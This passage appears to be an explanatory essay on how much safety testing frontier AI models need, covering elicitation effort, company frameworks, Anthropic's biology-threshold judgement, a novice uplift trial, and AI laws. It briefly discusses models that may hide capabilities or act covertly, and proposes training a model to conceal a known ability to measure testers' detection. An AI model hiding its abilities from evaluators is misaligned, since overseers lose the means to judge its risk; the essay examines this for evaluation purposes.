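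The Act also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform against the principles and to publish a report every year. A company commits a crime under the Act if it gives the authorities false information relevant to a vehicle's safety or withholds such information. A manufacturer that left 40% of its hazards open and concealed this from the regulator could therefore be prosecuted even if nobody had been hurt.

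## Frontier AI models, where no standard sets the amount

Rules for driverless cars at least start from a comparison with a competent human driver, but developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have no similar starting point. A supplier of aircraft software can look up the objectives for its software's level in DO-178C, and a carmaker can do much the same in ISO 26262. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide for themselves how much safety assurance is enough.

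No standard sets the amount partly because a general-purpose model has no single function. Engineers can list the ways aircraft brakes might fail and set a tolerable rate for each. A language model may help one user write software and another plan experiments, and some of the worst outcomes would involve deliberate misuse. A target for failures per hour would therefore mean little. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a standards committee has little time to learn from one generation before the next arrives.

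Barrett and colleagues examine an *inability argument*, the argument that a model is acceptably safe because it lacks the ability to cause a certain harm. For cyberattacks, one of the two main claims is that even without safeguards, the model would not make attackers more effective at conventional attacks in any realistic setting. The evidence for such a claim is largely that testers looked for a dangerous capability and did not find it, so the strength of the argument depends on how thoroughly they looked.

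### What effort means in capability testing

Testers call the work of drawing out a model's abilities *elicitation*. It includes writing good instructions, giving the model search engines and software tools, removing its tendency to refuse, and letting it try again. The table shows how Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, according to the system card it published with the model in 2026. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.)

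| Kind of effort | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Removing refusals | People mostly tested an earlier version without the usual safeguards, though it still occasionally refused or underperformed |
| Attempts | Eight on a task about designing RNA sequences, and eight under each of five conditions on a task about the shells of a harmless virus |
| Time and computing | Two hours and one million tokens for each basic RNA attempt; 24 hours and two million tokens for each attempt at the virus task |
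| People | A panel of specialists who rated the model's help, and five biologists who each worked with an expert in using language models |
| Length of the team exercise | 16 hours |

More effort in testing can change a model's score, so the score depends on both the model and the testing arrangements. In one version of the RNA task, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, along with 24 hours and two million tokens. The model did better on every measure than it had in the basic version, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reports and how much from the extra time.

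The number of attempts matters most for things a model can do only occasionally. If a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts, the chance that eight attempts all fail is about two in three, but 100 attempts will almost certainly include at least one success. By the calculation used for foggy road signs, eight failures in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 31%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take 299 straight failures. But repetition helps attackers only if they can tell which attempt worked. A hacker may find out within seconds, while somebody designing a biological agent might need months in a laboratory.

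Test budgets matter for a similar reason. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) prices the newer model at $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the token allowance for one basic RNA attempt would cost at most $40. A team with $100,000 could buy 2,500 times as much. Anthropic's higher biology threshold concerns what a "well-resourced team" could do, so a test with a small budget may provide little evidence of whether a model has reached it.

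Invented figures can show how a weak search affects an inability argument. Suppose that before any tests, experts think there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and the tests then find no sign of it.

| Chance that the tests would find the ability if it existed | Chance that the model has it anyway |
|---|---|
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 95% | 5% |

The weakest tests should hardly change the experts' minds. Testers rarely know which row applies to their tests. A company could get a rough idea by training a model to hide a known ability and seeing how often testers who had not been told about the ability found it.

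### What three companies' frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a framework that defines dangerous levels of capability and describes what the company will do when a model reaches them. The table uses Anthropic's 2026 documents, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

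| Company | What triggers more work | What the company must justify |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that advances the frontier gets expensive tests, such as trials with human participants, which Anthropic may omit for lesser models. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger protections | Whether each model crosses a threshold, and why the overall risk from all its models is acceptable |
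| OpenAI | Results of automated tests can lead to "deep dives", such as work with outside experts. A "High" capability requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also requires them during development | Whether a model has reached a threshold, and why its safeguards reduce the risk enough. An internal advisory group reviews both and can ask for more evidence |
| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests have alert thresholds, which are supposed to give notice before a model reaches a "critical capability level" | Why release is acceptable once a model has reached such a level, in a safety case that a company governance body reviews |

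None of the three specifies how many experts must examine a model, how many attempts it gets or how long the testing lasts. Some earlier versions were more specific about timing. In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time their effective computing power, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more hardware, had grown sixfold. That schedule didn't set the amount of testing, so a team could have met it with a few hours' work each time.

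The thresholds resemble assurance levels, but they depend on test results. Safety engineers can set a DO-178C level before anyone has tested the software, so careless work on a flight computer doesn't lower its level. A frontier developer has to test a model to find out which level it has reached, so superficial tests may put a dangerous model in a category that calls for fewer safeguards and less further testing.

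The developer also writes the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists five changes to the company's policy since the previous edition, two of which concern thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Aviation standards change far more slowly. Quick revision lets a company fix a poor definition before it causes harm, but the company could also move a threshold that its next model was about to cross. Listing the changes at least lets outsiders compare the two versions.

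Part of that *Risk Report* is close to a safety case. It uses eight numbered claims, some with subclaims, to argue that misaligned models pose a low risk. One claim is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and another is that Anthropic's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. Anthropic acknowledges in a limitations section that covert abilities might be stronger than it believes and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately, but many are worded as "unlikely" or "somewhat likely", which two readers may interpret differently.

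### Whether Claude Mythos 5.2 crossed the biology threshold

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. The test for CB-2 is whether a well-resourced team with the model could do work, from design to use, that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic's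 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treated that model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2.

The reasoning behind that judgement is easiest to follow from the earlier card for Mythos 5.1. On most of the automated tests, that model did well enough to cause concern:

- It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable.
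- On questions about virology that included images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts.
- It beat at least three-quarters of 57 skilled human participants on the RNA task, although they had worked for only two or three hours.

On a test of evading the safety checks that DNA manufacturers apply to orders, the model met every criterion for only one of ten targets. But Anthropic doubts that the scores reflect what would work in reality, and plans to retire the test.

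Anthropic regards automated tests as necessary but insufficient, so it relied on reports from people who had worked with the model. They found that it rarely produced new ideas, accepted weak questions, presented guesses as firm estimates and sometimes misrepresented published findings. Better instructions and tools reduced some of these faults, but the shortage of ideas persisted, which is the best reason to think the problem came from the model rather than from the testers' effort.

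The human evidence came from few people, and they disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's, the biology specialists gave the model a median of 2. Two chemistry specialists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. With a panel this small, replacing one or two members could change the results considerably.

The team exercise was more worrying than the conclusion suggests. Five teams, all using the model, planned how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had biologists with more general backgrounds. Graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams' submissions from the general teams', and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic,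 concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

That is close to the substitution CB-2 describes. It falls short because the specialists were not world leaders, no team worked without the model, and nobody carried out the plans. Five teams are also too few to measure a difference reliably. Still, Anthropic puts much weight on mistakes that only an expert would catch, and a well-resourced team could hire ordinary experts to catch them.

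For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran larger exercises of the same length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new system card, quotes the main results:

| Result for Mythos 5.2 | How it bears on CB-2 |
|---|---|
| No team's report, with this or any earlier model, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Against crossing, though teams had only 16 hours |
| Graders thought the submissions would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | Shows a large saving of time, which is not the same as replacing rare expertise |
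| 27 of 32 responses, across two scenarios, called the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | Shows that users found it valuable, but the participants were guessing about work they had not tried |
| Teams had significant trouble with tools and product features | The scores may understate what a better-equipped team could do |
| The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited literature of only shallow relevance | Against crossing, and consistent with the faults of earlier models |

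Mowshowitz calls the gains modest and agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably does not cross CB-2. The low feasibility scores and repeated failures of judgement make the conclusion about CB-2 reasonable. But the estimated time saved was nearly 80% higher than for a model released 48 days earlier, which is hard to call modest if the graders were right.

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that Anthropic did not make clear what result would have triggered the threshold. Without that, a reader can see that the scores went up but not how far they are from the threshold. If each model is only slightly better than the last, comparisons with the previous model could continue to look reassuring after the total change has become dangerous. Mowshowitz also doubts that these methods would catch a sudden advance beforehand, such as someone finding a way around the models' usual failings.

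Anthropic could answer the first complaint by publishing its criteria before testing. For example, it could say that it will run a second, longer exercise if two teams score above 6 for feasibility. Any such number would be partly arbitrary, but Anthropic would have chosen it before knowing whether using it would delay a release.

Anthropic's handling of AI research suggests that a numerical criterion can make it clear how close a decision is, even if it doesn't settle the argument. Anthropic found that earlier models had not crossed the threshold partly because AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. He therefore disputes the decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

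METR's work also shows how the terms of access limit outside scrutiny. METR (2026) assessed an early version of Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement that covered AI research, not biology. It had access to the model and some information from Anthropic, and recorded its observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR directs readers to a later assessment that drew on much more internal information. The Nimrod inquiry found that an independent adviser's approval gives little assurance if the adviser has not examined the evidence.

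Anthropic also reduced its dependence on the CB-2 decision by restricting access to some biology capabilities. It did this even though it judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, acting as if that answer were less certain. If the tests were wrong, the restrictions would make the consequences less severe. The protection is weaker for people approved to use Mythos, so the case for safety depends partly on the quality of the approval process.

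### A costly trial of models that are already old

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps people with laboratory work is to test them in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together represented the main steps in producing a virus.

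Four of the 77 people in the group with language models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%). The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

This was a far more realistic test than a set of questions. It is good evidence that the models of that time did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence about smaller effects. If the models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

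The paper appeared in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. By November, Mythos 5.2 was available and the models in the trial were more than a year old. If another trial followed the same schedule, developers would again have replaced the models by the time the results appeared, because only 48 days separated Opus 5.5 from Mythos 5.2.

Evidence that a model cannot do something goes out of date much faster than evidence that it can. If the novices had succeeded with the 2025 models, there would be good reason to expect them to succeed with better ones, but their failure does not show that they would fail with later models. The result also concerns novices and known techniques, so it is far more relevant to CB-1 than to CB-2, and Anthropic already treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities.

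A more lasting lesson from the trial may be that language models' high scores on biology tests did not reliably translate into practical ability for novices. A developer that relies on automated tests therefore has to explain how the scores relate to practical work, and may need to run an occasional large trial to check that explanation.

### Rules or principles

Governments could set requirements instead of leaving these choices to companies. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of writing them. A *principle* might require only that frontier AI be safe and secure, while a *rule* might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. Most actual requirements fall between the two.

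Rules give developers more certainty than principles do and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better when a regulator does not yet know which behaviour would make people safest. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, having regulators closely supervise how companies apply them, and urgently building regulators' expertise. They expect the requirements to become more specific over time.

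They base this on three assumptions: the risks are changing and poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and developers are in the best position to improve them. Anthropic's experience supports the first two. Its recent models exceeded the best human results on many of its automated tests of AI research, so it no longer ran those tests on Mythos 5.1. A law requiring those tests would have kept companies running them after they could no longer distinguish one model from the next.

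The third assumption is more open to dispute. Developers know their models best, but they also lose money when a release is late, and a regulator with few experts may have to accept their account. The proposal therefore depends on close supervision. If a government adopted the principles but postponed hiring experts, companies would in practice still decide largely for themselves.

The choice can also differ between parts of the work. A list of biology tests may be obsolete within a year, but some procedural rules would stay useful for longer. A regulator could require every developer to report how many experts took part, how many attempts the model had and how much computing it could use, and to state beforehand which results would lead to further tests. These rules would make it much harder to present a weak search as a strong one, though they would not show that a model was safe.

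### What the law requires

Lawmakers have so far mostly made companies publish and follow their own frameworks. The table compares one European code and three American state laws.

| Rules | What they fix for every large developer | How they treat the amount of testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | A written framework, a report on each model, and evaluation by outsiders with some exceptions | Mainly asks for a justification, with some standards for the quality of tests |
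| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A published framework, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports within 15 days | The developer describes its own approach |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A published framework, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The developer describes its own approach |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Duties similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | The developer describes its own approach, and an auditor checks it |

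The European code gives the most detail on effort. Companies can use it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers only the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm. Companies that sign it agree to use methods at least as good as the state of the art. Their testers must be as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, so the effort required depends on what a realistic attacker could do rather than on what budget is convenient. The code also gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations.

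Even so, the code does not say how many experts or attempts are enough. A company must explain to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risks are acceptable, including its margin of safety and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The code sets a few fixed minimums and otherwise relies on companies' justifications. How well this works depends on whether the AI Office has the staff to challenge them.

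California's SB 53 requires less. A large developer must publish how it assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it takes account of recognised standards. It must do what it has published, and it breaks the law if it makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a regulator's approval before releasing a model. A company could therefore comply by promising little testing and doing only that much, although competitors, journalists and customers could read the promise.

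New York has similar requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is a small sum for companies of this size, so the public record may influence their behaviour more than the penalty. The shorter deadline for reporting incidents should help regulators learn sooner when a developer's tests have missed something, but it does not specify how much testing is required.

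Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its framework could find that it skipped a promised test or released a model without the required review. But the auditor has no accepted standard for judging whether the promised tests were demanding enough. If a framework promises "expert testing" and the company consults three experts, the auditor can confirm that the company kept its promise, but not that it should have consulted thirty.
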